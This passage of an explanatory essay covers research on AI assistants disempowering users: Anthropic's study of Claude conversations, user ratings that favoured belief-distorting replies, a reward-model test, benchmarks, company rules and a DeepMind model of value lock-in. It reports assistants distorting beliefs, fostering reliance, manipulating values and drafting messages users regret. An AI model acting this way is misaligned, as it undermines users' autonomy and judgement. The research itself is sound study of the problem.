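The team also classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, such as regret about a message Claude had written. But users who had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it still gave high ratings, seemingly unaware of the problem.

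Anthropic could in principle correct for this with a reward model that scores disempowering answers low. The team tested one of the company's reward models on 360 prompts written to invite such answers. They generated 32 answers to each prompt with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used the reward model to choose among them. This made disempowering answers neither much more common nor much rarer, so this reward model did not favor them, as users seemed to, but it did not protect users from them either.

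Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations during the year, especially from about June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the increase took months, so the new models probably don't fully explain it. Users also began discussing personal subjects more often, but the rates rose within those subjects too.

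A change in which conversations people rate could have caused some of the increase. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering and that 500 of the others are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model stops making those mistakes, users no longer submit those complaints, and 10 out of 500 rated conversations are disempowering. The rate has doubled, but the number of disempowering conversations is the same. Sharma and colleagues could not separate this from other explanations, such as people becoming more willing to confide in Claude.

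### How much harm did it do?

In the December sample, 0.048% of conversations contained signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and 0.018% contained signs that a user had done something they regretted or that did not fit their values. The first figure is roughly a tenth of the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs. Sharma and colleagues consider both figures lower bounds, because someone who regrets sending a message may never return to tell the chatbot. The classifier could also overcount, since it has to judge whether a belief is false from one side's account.

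A larger problem is that nobody knows what these users would have done without Claude. A friend who had heard only one side of a quarrel might also have called the partner toxic, and people also regret messages to their exes that they wrote without a chatbot. The study examined each conversation separately, so it could not show whether anyone became worse at making decisions over a year. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews, research that follows users across conversations, and randomised trials. They cite two trials by other researchers in which people used AI over a longer period, neither of which found clear lasting benefits for wellbeing. That is a reason not to assume that the good conversations make up for the bad ones.

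### Benchmarks and company rules

HumanAgencyBench (Sturgeon et al., 2025) uses simulated requests to test whether assistants ask clarifying questions, avoid manipulating the user's values, correct misinformation, leave important decisions to the user, encourage learning, and keep social boundaries. The 20 models tested showed low to moderate support for human agency. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation.

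A benchmark can compare different companies' assistants on the same requests, which the Claude study could not do. But the Claude study included real users' replies, and a simulated request cannot show whether someone will ask the same question every day for a month. The two also treat skills differently. An assistant that writes a working program without explaining it may score lower on the benchmark for failing to encourage learning, but Sharma and colleagues would not count this as disempowerment if the user only wanted the program.

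Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which the company uses to train Claude's character, is closer to Sharma's view on this point. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting to learn programming. It asks Claude to consider people's long-term wellbeing as well as their immediate wishes, and to care whether someone who comes for emotional support has other sources of it. Besides these reasons about the user, the constitution gives one about society. It describes independent thinking as something society needs to make good collective decisions, in the same part as its warnings about concentrated power.

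OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, forbids the assistant to steer users to pursue its own agenda. Under the October 2025 version, the assistant should also respect people's ties to the real world and not encourage isolation or emotional reliance. These rules are easier to check than Anthropic's standard, because a tester can recognise a reply that discourages someone from seeing friends more easily than they can judge what a stranger would endorse on reflection. But a polite assistant with no agenda might never break OpenAI's rules, even if a user handed it every decision.

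Anthropic collected its 1.5 million conversations a month before it published the constitution, so the study cannot show how well the new wording works.

### For the user's sake, or for humanity's?

Alignment researchers may have come to see user autonomy as worth protecting for its own sake, or they may have accepted it as a research topic only after someone described its loss as a path to catastrophe.

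The order of events favours the second reading. Christiano, Critch and Krueger, and Kokotajlo all discussed human judgement because of what its decline would do to humanity, and the large study of users came a year after *Gradual Disempowerment* and used part of its title. Duvenaud in 2025 put the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70–80%. Douglas belongs to the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group. The argument also connected dependent users to global catastrophe, as Coefficient Giving's call for governance research required. Karnofsky, who had put the effects of widespread use last in 2016, commented on the user study before it came out.

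The study fits this reading less well. Sharma and colleagues connect their work to catastrophe. They expect people with AI assistants to outcompete people without them before AI replaces workers altogether. If the assistants distort what those people value, more and more important work will express values that are not really human. But they also write that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much distortion of individual users. If they cared about users only as a step towards catastrophe, they probably wouldn't have weakened their own case this way, or counted messages to former partners that users regretted sending. Their account of values draws on the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, who tried to help clients recognise what mattered to them.

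Work from later in 2026 also treats a change in users' values as a problem for alignment. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, worked at Google DeepMind on a mathematical model of people who each have a personal assistant. The assistant learns its user's values from the past, and its influence pulls the user back towards them. In simplified form, with V for the user's values, M for the assistant's picture of them and E for the values that suit present circumstances, each step is:

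new V = V + a(M − V) + w(E − V)

new M = M + r(V − M)

Here a is the strength of the assistant's pull, w is how fast the user learns from experience, and r is how fast the assistant updates its picture of the user. For example, if someone becomes a parent, the values that suit their life might move from 0 to 1. With w = 0.1 and no assistant, they cover 65% of the distance in ten steps. With an assistant that pulls strongly (a = 0.3) and updates slowly (r = 0.05), they cover only 29%. If the assistant updates ten times as fast, they cover 49%.

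Tomašev and colleagues call the danger "value lock-in". An assistant that would pass most tests of alignment can still cause it, because it is faithful to what its user used to want. In their model, people also keep using an assistant as long as it agrees with them, even when both have lost touch with the world around them. The model assumes that assistants influence values, so it cannot show how strongly real ones do. Influence is also not always bad. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

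The group is mainly interested in how the values of whole populations change, so even this work doesn't focus directly on individual users. But its case for solving the problem doesn't depend on the risk of human extinction. The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning accepted *Who's in Charge?* as a poster, which suggests that reviewers outside the safety community took the subject seriously.

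On this evidence, user autonomy probably entered alignment research because of its link to catastrophe, and some of the researchers who took it up then found it worth studying for the users' sake. Only a few papers support the second claim. A better test would be whether the field funds the interviews that Sharma and colleagues recommend, because talking to people a month after they sent a message Claude had written would reveal a lot about how the chatbot affected them and almost nothing about whether humanity will keep control of its institutions.
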